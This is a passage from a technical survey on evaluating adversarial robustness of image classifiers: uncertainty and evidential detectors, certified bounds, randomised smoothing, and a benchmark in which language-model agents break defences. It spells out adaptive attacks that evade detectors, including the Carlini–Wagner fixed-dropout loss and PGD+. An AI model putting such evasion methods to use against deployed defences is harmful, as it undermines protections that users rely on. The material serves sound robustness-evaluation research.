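An evidential network needs only one pass. It outputs an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each of K classes and sets αₖ = eₖ + 1. The αₖ values define a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities. With S = Σ αₖ, the predicted probability of class k is αₖ/S, and the uncertainty from lack of evidence, called vacuity, is K/S. In a two-class problem, α = (9, 1) and α = (90, 10) both give the first class 90%, but the vacuity is 0.2 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

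A confident prediction also has low vacuity. Each α is at least 1, so vacuity can't exceed (1 − p)K/(K − 1), where p is the highest predicted probability. With ten classes and p = 0.99, vacuity is at most 0.011. An ordinary attack that produces a confident wrong answer therefore produces low vacuity as well.

### The dropout detector

The uncertainty detector in the 2017 study of ten detectors was by Feinman et al., who ran the classifier L times with dropout and computed

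U(x) = (1/L) Σᵣ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σᵣ Fᵣ(x)‖²,

where Fᵣ(x) is the vector of class probabilities on pass r. This is the variance of the predictions, added up over the classes. For the first image in the table above, U is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32, and for the second it is zero. The detector rejects an image if U exceeds a threshold.

On MNIST, a threshold of 0.02 caught 96% of simple attacks with under 1% false positives. Carlini and Wagner then used their stronger attack without adapting it to the detector. The detector caught 75% of the adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, whereas most of the other detectors did worse on CIFAR-10.

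Their first adaptive attack combined the classifier and detector into one function, as they had done for other detectors, but the dropout detector still caught 60% of the images. The attack relies on a single balancing constant, which did not work here because the uncertainty measure U depends on probabilities that vary too widely during the search.

Carlini and Wagner dropped U from the loss altogether. They drew K dropout patterns, kept them fixed, and looked for an image to which all K of the resulting networks gave the same wrong label. The new loss was

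ℓ′(x) = Σⱼ max( max over i ≠ t of Zⱼ(x)ᵢ − Zⱼ(x)ₜ, −κ ),

where Zⱼ(x) holds the logits of network j and t is the target class. The −κ means that the attack gains nothing by making one network more confident once its target class leads by κ, so it turns to the networks that it has not yet fooled. If the average probability of the target reaches 0.99, U can be at most 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199, which is just under the MNIST threshold.

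The revised attack succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who had stopped at the first adaptive attack would have concluded that the detector was fairly good.

The detector did make attacks harder. The average ℓ2 change needed to fool the model and evade the detector rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where it was nearly noticeable, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, where it remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this the only defence in their study that was not completely broken, and thought randomisation was the most promising direction for future work. An average of 1.1 is more than twice the now-standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so the same attack would probably have failed on many images at that budget. But the attack was targeted, and an untargeted one would usually need a smaller change.

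### Errors in the Bayesian results

Several later papers reported that Bayesian neural networks resist attacks or that their uncertainty can be used to detect them. Feng and colleagues examined the code of four such papers and found that mistakes in the evaluation explained the results.

Smith and Gal (2018) had used dropout on photographs of cats and dogs and concluded that model uncertainty in particular could help detect attacks. Their code had three faults:

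- It left the normalisation layers in training mode, in which they rescale each image using statistics of the whole batch. The clean, noisy and attacked images were in separate batches, so these statistics could reveal which group an image came from.
- It clipped the noisy control images to values between 0 and 1, although their pixels ran from 0 to 255. This made them nearly identical and gave them very low uncertainty, which flattered the detector.
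- It applied softmax twice. Bayesian code usually outputs probabilities, because it averages them over passes, while standard attack libraries expect logits and apply softmax themselves. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23. This flattens the predictions and weakens the attack.

With the faults corrected, the detector did no better than random rejection, and model uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. A stronger attack started on the network with dropout switched off, then lowered the uncertainty of the full version. This attack reduced accuracy to 2%.

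Carbone et al. (2020) and Bortolussi et al. (2022) reported that Bayesian networks kept nearly all their accuracy on MNIST. Their code applied softmax twice and averaged the gradients of separate networks. For a defence that averages predictions, this is a weaker form of EOT than following the gradient of the averaged prediction. Very large logits also caused numerical overflow, which gave many images a gradient of zero. Feng and colleagues scaled the logits down by a factor of 100 during the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and parameter-space variational inference (PSVI) are two ways of estimating the distribution over a Bayesian network's weights.

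| Method | Reported, FGSM | Reported, PGD | Corrected, FGSM | Corrected, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% | 97.0% | 11.62% | 2.19% |
| PSVI | 93.6% | 93.8% | 51.45% | 0.07% |

In the original figures, both networks were slightly more accurate under PGD than under the one-step FGSM, which was already a warning sign. Feng and colleagues do not dispute Carbone et al.'s theoretical analysis, which concerns networks with unlimited data.

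Zhang et al. (2021) trained a Bayesian network with an extra penalty for robustness. Their attack used the gradient of a single randomly sampled network, and its PGD step size was at least 10,000 even though pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. Fixing these two faults and the double softmax lowered accuracy under PGD from 11.38% to 4.22% at a perturbation budget of 0.16, and from 3.64% to 0.04% at 0.3.

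### Attacking accuracy, then uncertainty

Feng and colleagues also trained their own Bayesian networks using dropout, PSVI, HMC and function-space variational inference (FSVI), which is more recent and known for good uncertainty estimates. HMC is the most accurate method but is too slow for large networks, so they used it only for small ones on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

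Feng and colleagues' adaptive attack, PGD+, first takes 40 PGD steps away from the network's own prediction, then 40 more that lower total uncertainty, staying within the budget around the original image throughout. The order matters because lowering uncertainty usually makes the network more confident in its current label, whether that label is right or wrong. They found this attack stronger than using all 80 steps to reduce accuracy or to optimise a weighted sum of the two goals.

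They tested the detectors on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, rejecting the most uncertain first. Average selective accuracy is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network labels every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly, random rejection scores 50%, a perfect detector about 85%, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first about 15%. (Feng and colleagues give the limits as 87.5% and 12.5%, which assumes that accuracy changes in a straight line. But rejecting 25 attacked images out of 100 leaves 50 correct answers out of 75, or 67%, where a straight line would give 75%.)

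The CIFAR-10 results are for a ResNet-18 at 8/255:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Selective, FGSM | Selective, PGD | Selective, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 94.12% | 4.23% | 76.97% | 22.85% | 19.73% |
| PSVI | 94.75% | 5.25% | 82.38% | 19.78% | 19.89% |
| FSVI | 93.48% | 5.18% | 85.16% | 20.82% | 20.09% |
| Ordinary network | 93.46% | 4.74% | – | – | – |

The Bayesian networks were no more robust than the ordinary one, and using their uncertainty to detect attacks was badly counterproductive because it mostly rejected clean images. PGD had this effect even though it didn't target uncertainty. It keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it tends to end far past the decision boundary. FGSM takes only one step and often stops near the boundary, so these detectors look good against it.

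A defender could reverse the rule and reject images for which the model's uncertainty is too low. The attacker would then stop the second stage once the uncertainty was about the same as for a typical clean image.

HMC did better than the other methods. On MNIST it had a selective accuracy of 60.16% under PGD+, which is above random rejection, although its plain accuracy under PGD was only 0.57%. On FashionMNIST it scored 41.30%. Feng and colleagues describe every method as failing, which is slightly too strong for the MNIST result. Nobody knows whether HMC's advantage would hold on a large network or under an attack tuned for HMC.

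### Changing uncertainty in either direction

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, generalise the second stage. The attacker chooses a target distribution q over the classes and searches for an allowed image x′ that minimises

KL(q ‖ p(·|x′)) = Σₖ qₖ log( qₖ / pₖ(x′) ),

where p is the prediction averaged over the network's possible weights. The attack needs only samples from the network's predictions.

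If q puts all its probability on one class t, the expression reduces to −log pₜ(x′). This is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary targeted attack, so a targeted attack that runs long enough already lowers the network's uncertainty. If q gives every class the same probability, the attack makes the network as uncertain as possible.

Arce and colleagues tested attacks that raise uncertainty and attacks that lower it on a small Bayesian network with two hidden layers of ten units. The network had learned MNIST digits and was supposed to be uncertain about pictures of letters. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, attacks raised the entropy of the digits so much that uncertainty was almost useless for telling them from letters. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but at the same budget it also removed most of the difference. This experiment tested the detection of unfamiliar inputs rather than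 adversarial ones, and the network was very small. Feng and colleagues found the same weakness in larger networks. When they altered photographs of house numbers to lower the uncertainty of their CIFAR-10 networks, the networks' average selective accuracy fell from 78–81% to about 15%.

An attacker can make a system reject legitimate images by altering them to raise the model's uncertainty. Robust accuracy with rejection doesn't measure this failure, because it counts the rejection of an altered image as a success. If rejections are a burden, for instance because a person has to check each one, the evaluator should measure this attack separately.

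Large pretrained models can also become more certain under attack. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, attacked CLIP with AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, using a perturbation budget of only 1/255. CLIP's uncertainty was often lower on attacked CIFAR-10 images than on clean ones, and other datasets showed the same trend. Neither attack is designed to lower uncertainty, so a detector that rejects uncertain images would fail here even against an attacker who didn't know it existed.

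Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on adversarial images to restore the expected order, in which the model is more uncertain about attacked images than clean ones. The same two attacks are a much weaker test of this fix, because an attacker who knew about it would also try to lower the model's uncertainty.

### Evidential detectors

In an early test of evidential networks with FGSM, *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) found that uncertainty rose as the attack grew stronger, but stated that the experiment was not meant to propose a defence. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports higher vacuity on attacked CIFAR-100 images when training penalises evidence for wrong classes more heavily. It also reports that adversarial training of these models is sensitive to the size of the penalty and can become ineffective. Because FGSM and PGD affected the Bayesian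 networks so differently, neither result shows how the uncertainty behaves under a strong attack.

Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026) propose a more ambitious detector in *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*. It transforms each image in several ways that should preserve its label and runs a trained evidential network on all the copies. It then computes a conflict score C, which rises when the evidence for a class varies between copies or when one copy supports several classes. It averages the α values over the copies and multiplies the averages by exp(−δC), where δ sets the strength of the adjustment. This scaling leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged but increases the vacuity K/S, for example by a factor of 2.7 when δC is 1. Since the adjusted α values can fall below 1, a confident prediction no longer guarantees low vacuity.

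The 2025 preprint *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* reports that its detector accepted 1.25% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 20.00% for a plain evidential network. On MNIST, the share of attacked images accepted fell from 52.21% to 15.51%, while the share of clean images accepted fell from 96.61% to 94.18%.

The results table lists the attack only as ℓ2 PGD, so it is unclear whether the attack targeted the uncertainty score. The 1.25% is evidence about the worst case only if the attacker's gradients passed through the transformations and the conflict adjustment. Barker and colleagues prove that C approaches zero when all the copies give identical evidence concentrated on one class. An attacker targeting the score would therefore look for an image whose copies all get the same confident wrong label, much as Carlini and Wagner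 did with dropout patterns.

The share of clean images accepted also matters. The plain evidential network accepted only 67.34% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Its 95.88% accuracy probably covers only those accepted images, in which case it accepted and correctly labelled about 65% of all clean images. Its robust accuracy with rejection can't be higher than that, however many attacks it catches.

### A detector for batches of images

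*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of images contains attacks, without identifying which images are attacks. It compares the batch with a reference set of clean images, using the features that the classifier computes just before its output. One statistic measures how widely these features spread across the batch. Another measures how each image's features vary when the method repeatedly adds random noise to the image. To set the threshold, the method pools the two sets of images, repeatedly divides them at random and recomputes the combined statistic each time. This guarantees that it flags at most 5% of clean batches, provided that they come from the same distribution as the reference set.

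Zhou and colleagues did target the detector's statistic, using a version of PGD that lowered it while raising the classifier's loss. The table shows the share of attacked CIFAR-10 batches that were detected at a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Statistic | Ordinary PGD, 10 images | Adaptive, 10 images | Adaptive, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
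| Combined | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

Under ordinary PGD, the spread statistic looked twice as good as the noise statistic, but under the adaptive attack it was half as good. The combined test held up much better than either, and the evidence for it is stronger than for any other uncertainty detector discussed here. A stronger attack might still lower the 81.8%, because this one optimised two objectives at once and they may have conflicted.

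An attacker who needs only one success can also hide a single adversarial image among many clean ones. When 40 of the 50 images in a batch were clean, the combined test detected only 35.0% of the batches, even under ordinary PGD. The test also flags harmless changes, such as a new camera, if they alter the same statistics. It is better suited to monitoring traffic for large-scale attacks than to protecting each prediction, and its detection rate can't be compared with robust accuracy.

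### Uncertainty combined with adversarial training

The best argument for uncertainty-based detectors is that they can help a robust classifier, even if they can't protect a weak one. If no allowed change to the input moves the predicted probabilities much, their entropy can't change much either. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) gives a bound for evidential networks. If an attack changes every log αₖ by at most ρ, it changes each predicted probability by a factor of at most exp(2ρ). For ρ = 0.1 this factor is 1.22, so a probability of 0.50 stays between 0.41 and 0.61. The decision to accept or reject can then change only for images whose uncertainty was already near the threshold.

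Their training method, EV-AT, uses PGD to find the change that most disturbs the α values and penalises the network for the difference. This encourages a small ρ but doesn't guarantee one.

They compared it with existing forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and measured the share of all images that the system accepts with a wrong label, averaged over every possible threshold. For an error rate e, this average is e/2 if the system rejects images at random and e²/2 if it always rejects the errors first. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these formulas. Like TRADES, IKL-AT trains the network to make similar predictions on clean and attacked images.

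| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Accepted errors under AutoAttack | Perfect ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.11% | 51.63% | 12.32% | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| TRADES | 84.53% | 52.92% | 12.82% | 11.1% | 23.5% |
| IKL-AT | 85.04% | 56.18% | 11.27% | 9.6% | 21.9% |
| EV-AT | 88.16% | 55.38% | 10.70% | 10.0% | 22.3% |

Higher robust accuracy did not always mean fewer accepted errors. Under AutoAttack, TRADES had 1.3 points higher robust accuracy than standard adversarial training but accepted slightly more errors. EV-AT accepted the fewest errors, although IKL-AT had higher robust accuracy.

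Under attack, all four methods' uncertainty rankings are much closer to perfect than to random, although Sournac and colleagues conclude that uncertainty no longer separates right from wrong answers. But the test may have been too easy. If they kept AutoAttack's default of returning the unaltered image when it fails, most of the correct answers came from clean images. AutoAttack is also designed only to change the predicted label, so the test included no attack designed to make the errors look certain. EV-AT's training attack does target the evidence, and the natural next step would be to test with a similar attack.

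Combining the two methods is therefore plausible but unproven in the worst case. Uncertainty is still useful against accidental errors. Feng and colleagues' networks had an average selective accuracy of about 99% on CIFAR-10 when half the images contained random noise as large as the attacks.

### A test protocol

These steps bring together Feng and colleagues' recommendations and the failures described above:

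1. **Fix the detector first.** Choose the uncertainty score, the number of passes and the threshold using clean images that are not in the test set. A false-positive rate of 1% is a good default.
2. **Check the code on clean and noisy images.** Keep dropout on and the normalisation layers fixed. Make sure that the attack applies softmax only once. An image's score should not depend on which other images are in its batch.
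3. **Run a strong attack that ignores the detector.** Use PGD or AutoAttack, not only FGSM or a minimum-norm attack, because those often stop near a boundary. Plot the uncertainty of clean and attacked images. If the attacked ones are already less uncertain, the detector has failed.
4. **Attack the label and the score together.** Follow the gradient of the averaged prediction if the defence averages. Try each wrong class as a target, then lower the uncertainty until the detector accepts the image. Also try switching between the two goals at each step, and count an image as broken if any version succeeds.
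5. **Include everything that feeds the score.** This means the transformed copies for a conflict-based detector and the whole batch for a statistical one. Repeat batch tests with only a few attacked images.
6. **Look for masked gradients.** Record the size of the gradients during the attack and test a much larger budget. If the attack stalls, start it from images that fool a version of the network without randomness.
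7. **Try to raise the uncertainty of correctly labelled images.** Report how many of them the detector then rejects.
8. **Score the saved images with fresh random passes.** Report robust accuracy with rejection and the true-positive rate at the chosen false-positive rate. Give the robust accuracy of the same classifier without the detector and of an adversarially trained one beside them.

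## Judging how close the result is to the true worst case

Accuracy under an attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower limit. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof rules out every allowed change that would alter the label. The label must be correct because the proof shows only that the prediction is stable. As Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a model can provably give the same wrong label to every image near one it misclassifies.

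Running both a proof and an attack on the same images sorts the correctly labelled ones into three groups: proved robust, broken and undecided. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) did this for 200 CIFAR-10 images and three networks trained to be certifiable. The table gives results for the better of two proof methods, and the last column is calculated from the others.

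| Training method | ℓ∞ budget | Clean | Certified | Under PGD | Undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 1/255 | 54.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% | 2 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 54.0% | 39.5% | 39.5% | 0 |
| DeepPoly | 1/255 | 59.5% | 49.0% | 51.0% | 4 |
| DeepPoly | 2/255 | 59.5% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 3 |
| Dual-WK | 1/255 | 42.0% | 38.5% | 39.0% | 1 |
| Dual-WK | 2/255 | 42.0% | 29.0% | 31.5% | 5 |

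In the second row the two limits are equal, so the network's robust accuracy on these images is exactly 39.5%, and no future attack can lower it. However, the limits hold only for the images tested. A sample of 200 has a standard error of about three points, which is larger than any gap in the table, so testing more images would improve these estimates more than a better attack would.

A narrow gap means the evaluator knows the true worst case precisely, but the defence can still be poor. These networks misclassify at least 40% of clean images.

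A wide gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can come from a weak attack, a weak proof or both. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents a new proof method for ℓ2 changes. On two CIFAR-10 networks, it achieved more than three times the certified accuracy of two leading methods. The networks were the same, so the earlier figures were low because the proofs were weak.

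### Exact verification and bound propagation

Many image classifiers consist of weighted sums and ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A verifier can write such a network as a system of constraints, add the perturbation budget, and use a solver to check whether any allowed image gives a wrong class the highest score. Given enough time, a complete verifier returns either an adversarial example or a proof that no such image exists.

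Exact verification is slow because each ReLU unit that could be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 20 such units allow about a million combinations. Brau and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, which makes exact verification of large networks impractical.

Bound propagation takes much less computation. It starts with the range of each pixel value, calculates the range of every unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, the image is certified.

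The ranges tend to be too wide. Suppose an input x can vary from 0.4 to 0.6, one unit computes a = 2x, another computes b = x, and the correct class leads by a − b − 0.3. This lead equals x − 0.3, so it never falls below 0.1. But if the calculation treats a and b as independent, it combines the lowest a (0.8) with the highest b (0.6) and gets 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1. Because this bound is negative, the calculation can't prove that the network is robust, even though it is.

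Two common remedies are linear bound propagation and branch and bound. Linear bound propagation carries formulas in x through the network instead of plain ranges, and in this example it would find the exact minimum of 0.1. Branch and bound splits the problem into smaller ones. Splitting the range of x into halves raises the worst bound from −0.1 to 0, and splitting it into quarters raises the bound to 0.05, which completes the proof. For image networks, verifiers usually split on whether a ReLU unit is on or off, because there are too many pixels to split. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines both.

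Running time still limits complete verification, even on networks trained for certification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) calls complete verification a major computational bottleneck. One of its problem sets uses seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks at perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 8/255, and deliberately includes images on which a leading verifier ran out of time. Certified accuracy needs to be reported with the time limit because an image that times out counts as uncertified.

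### Networks with a known sensitivity

A third approach limits how fast the network's outputs can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the vector of class scores by more than L · d. Under the ℓ2 norm, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

If L is 1 and the top class leads by 0.34, no change shorter than 0.24 can alter the label. The calculation needs only one pass through the network.

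Most ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but simple estimates of it are so large that the certified radius is too small to be useful. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary ResNet-56, the correct class led by 10.2, but a change to the image of size about 0.07 was enough to remove that lead. A network designed to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. A large lead is therefore not evidence of robustness unless L is known.

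### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier, however large, because it needs only the predicted labels. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p > 0.5 under the noise, the smoothed classifier's prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

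R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share p of the distribution below it. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64. For p = 0.99, R is 1.16, and for p = 0.5 it is zero.

The formula follows from a limit on how fast p can fall. Moving the image by a distance d changes Φ⁻¹(p) by at most d/σ, for any underlying classifier. The label keeps its majority as long as p is above 0.5, or equivalently Φ⁻¹(p) is above zero. An attacker therefore has to move the image by at least σΦ⁻¹(p) to change the label.

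Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it from samples and uses a lower confidence limit. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) states that the certificate then holds with probability at least 1 − α, where the evaluator chooses α. With 10,000 samples, α = 0.001 and 9,000 votes for the top class, the lower limit on p is about 0.89, which reduces R from 0.64 to 0.61. A unanimous vote gives a lower limit of 0.9993, so no image can have a certified radius above about 1.6 at this σ. Ten times as many samples would raise that maximum to 1.9.

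This guarantee is narrower than it may look:

- It applies to each image separately. At α = 0.001, up to ten of 10,000 test images could be expected to have a radius that is too large.
- It covers the smoothed classifier and gives no protection to the original one. A deployed system also votes over a finite number of samples, so it can occasionally return a different label from the ideal vote.
- It covers ℓ2 changes. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 on CIFAR-10 rules out ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.64/√3,072, or just under 3/255.

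Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt* that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image, which has limited most evaluations to at most 1,000 images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for example, certified 250 ImageNet images with 10,000 samples each. A result on 250 images can have a standard error of three percentage points, regardless of the quality of the proof.

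A higher noise level σ allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to classify, so no single σ is best at both small and large radii. Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and their failure probabilities add up. Compared with earlier methods that vary the noise, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. These gains are relative, so a 20% gain would raise certified accuracy from 40% to 48%.

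### The best certified results

LipNeXt has the best recent ℓ2 results with deterministic proofs, which have no failure probability. It is a network with L = 1 that Hu and colleagues scaled up to two billion parameters. The table compares it with the strongest earlier L = 1 networks reported in their paper. The CIFAR-10 networks were also trained on generated images.

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Earlier network, clean | Earlier network, certified | LipNeXt, clean | LipNeXt, certified |
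|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 87.2% | 78.3% | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 87.2% | 67.4% | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 87.2% | 54.5% | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 52.3% | 40.7% | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 18.8% | 14.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Randomised smoothing certifies more ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0, but with guarantees that can fail.

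Attack results on CIFAR-10 normally use an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at 0.42, so it cannot certify more than that at 0.5. The 20 models in Bunzel's survey average 76.36% accuracy under attack at 0.5, with similar clean accuracy (91.79%). The difference is at least 20 points, but it compares different models and does not measure the gap for any one of them. It may reflect both real robustness that nobody can prove and successful attacks that nobody has found.

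Attacking LipNeXt at 0.42 would help to separate these explanations. If accuracy fell to 57%, the proof would be nearly tight, and LipNeXt would be less robust than the leaderboard models appear to be. If accuracy stayed at 75%, either the proof would be loose or the attack weak. Hu and colleagues report no attack results, so the question is open.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is larger for ℓ∞. One certified classifier in Tramèr's 2022 comparison had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, whereas the current CIFAR-10 leader keeps 73.71% under attack at twice that budget. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based networks as the clear leaders in certification at 8/255. But LipNeXt's ℓ2 proofs don't carry over to that budget, because a radius of 0.42 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 1.9/255. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet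 image, even a radius of 1.0 covers less than one brightness step per pixel value.

### Testing the certificates

Code that applies a correct theorem can still produce false certificates. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler et al., who found exploitable errors in the reference code for one Lipschitz-based method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than would be possible if the certificates were correct.

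Such errors can come from the power method, a common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant. The method approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large. Rounding can also cause such errors. LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic to save time, and Brau and colleagues warn that its guarantee then depends on the numerical accuracy of the whole pipeline.

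Evaluators should therefore attack certified models as well. Accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be lower than certified accuracy on the same images, model and budget, so a lower figure means one of the programs has an error. A single counterexample inside the radius disproves a deterministic certificate. A smoothing certificate allows for a few failures, so the evaluator has to check whether there are more than α permits, using enough noise samples to confirm each one.

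### When no useful proof exists

For most defences, certified accuracy is zero or far below the accuracy under attack. Confidence in the attack result then depends on who has tried to lower it and how hard they tried. Developers have less reason than outsiders to break their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 defences, nearly all of which had already passed an adaptive attack by their developers.

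Outsiders need working code to check a defence's results easily. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to run the released code for 211 papers on defences, and could reproduce only 46 after a few hours of work on each. Most failures were due to outdated software libraries or missing instructions for installing the code or training the model. The other papers may still be correct, but their results are hard to check.

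Developers should release trained weights and saved adversarial images along with the code. An evaluator who has to retrain the model may get one whose gradients behave differently, as can happen with TRADES.

Openness can weaken security, because hiding whether a model has a defence can help against attackers who build adversarial examples on a substitute model. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine such attacks using 181 models in all. The attacks did more damage when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, the advantage of matching averaged at least 49.2 points of accuracy against undefended targets and 4.6 points against defended ones. But hiding this information doesn't raise worst-case robustness against an attacker who has the model. A company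 that wants to keep its weights private can still give them to independent evaluators.

### Deciding when to stop

The amount of computation alone is a poor measure of how thoroughly a defence has been tested, because a thousand restarts of an attack with a bad loss function all share the same flaw. A better rule is to stop when new kinds of attack no longer lower the measured robust accuracy.

A new kind of attack should change an assumption that the earlier ones shared. It might use a different loss, search without gradients, start from images that fool another model, replace a masked component differently, or follow the defence's actual decision rule. After each attack, the evaluator counts the images it broke that no earlier attack had. It is reasonable to stop when three new kinds in a row have each lowered robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point, provided that each attack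 can find planted adversarial examples. Those numbers are judgement calls, and the evaluator should fix them before starting.

Successive attacks on "Ensemble everything everywhere" lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy by 7.8, 21.4, 5.1, 16.2 and 0.4 points. An evaluator using this rule would have continued after each of the first four attacks, then tried at least two more kinds after the fifth. Against DUCAT, the four attacks in AutoAttack would count as one kind because they all treated a dummy class as a wrong label.

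The sample size limits what a failed attack can show. If 600 of 1,000 images have survived so far and the next attack breaks none of them, that attack would probably break at most 0.5% of the images that survived the earlier attacks in a larger test set (at 95% confidence). The bound applies only to that attack, and a different kind could still break all 600.

An evaluation report should list each attack in the order tried, with the best score so far, the number of steps, restarts and queries, the processor time, and any failed attempts, so that readers can judge the effort for themselves. A score that stays flat across several different attacks is more convincing than the same score from one long run. The attack frontiers of Scionis and colleagues show how the best score changes across a range of budgets.

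Robust accuracy is an average over images, so even a perfect estimate doesn't show how vulnerable the weakest images are. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) mislabelled 1% of CIFAR-10 training images, choosing ones close to a class boundary, and then trained a network adversarially. At 8/255, an attack restored the true label of 91.10% of the mislabelled images whose wrong labels the network had learned, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images. The comparison is uneven, because restoring a mislabelled image's true label should be easier than making the network misclassify a correctly labelled one. The result is evidence about unusually vulnerable images and doesn't show that the ordinary robust accuracy was overestimated.

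### Agents that attack defences

Independent evaluation would take much less work if a software agent could design adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well language-model agents do this. To build it, Carlini, Rando and colleagues started with 612,495 papers from the previous ten years and used a simple text classifier to select about 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. A language model narrowed these to 1,652 possible defences. The researchers then identified 211 distinct defences with public code, 46 of which ran. Because some papers contained several defences or had several implementations, the benchmark has 51 real implementations.

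They added 24 teaching versions from a Google self-study course. These are also published defences, but rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

The agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that the defence misclassifies. The agent that Carlini, Rando and colleagues built works in four stages modelled on a human evaluator's procedure: run the defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM and extend that to PGD. An attack counts as successful if it cuts accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy.

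The scores below come from the March 2025 version and from the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, that July.

| Agent | Version | Teaching versions broken | Real implementations broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Both | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | July | 87% | 37% |

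Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well at breaking the tidy teaching versions of defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real ones. Success on the teaching versions was therefore a poor predictor of success on research code.

Much of the difficulty was in preparing the defences for attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 differentiable. FGSM then worked on 13 and PGD on 11, so 29 of its 40 failures came before it had a gradient to use. No model in the March tests broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

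The success criterion makes the scores hard to interpret as a measure of evaluation quality. A defence whose accuracy falls from 86% to 42% counts as broken even if a better attack would reduce it to zero. But an agent that measured the leading RobustBench model perfectly would fail, because that model keeps well over half its clean accuracy. The full distribution of accuracies, which Carlini, Rando and colleagues prefer to a single score, avoids this problem.

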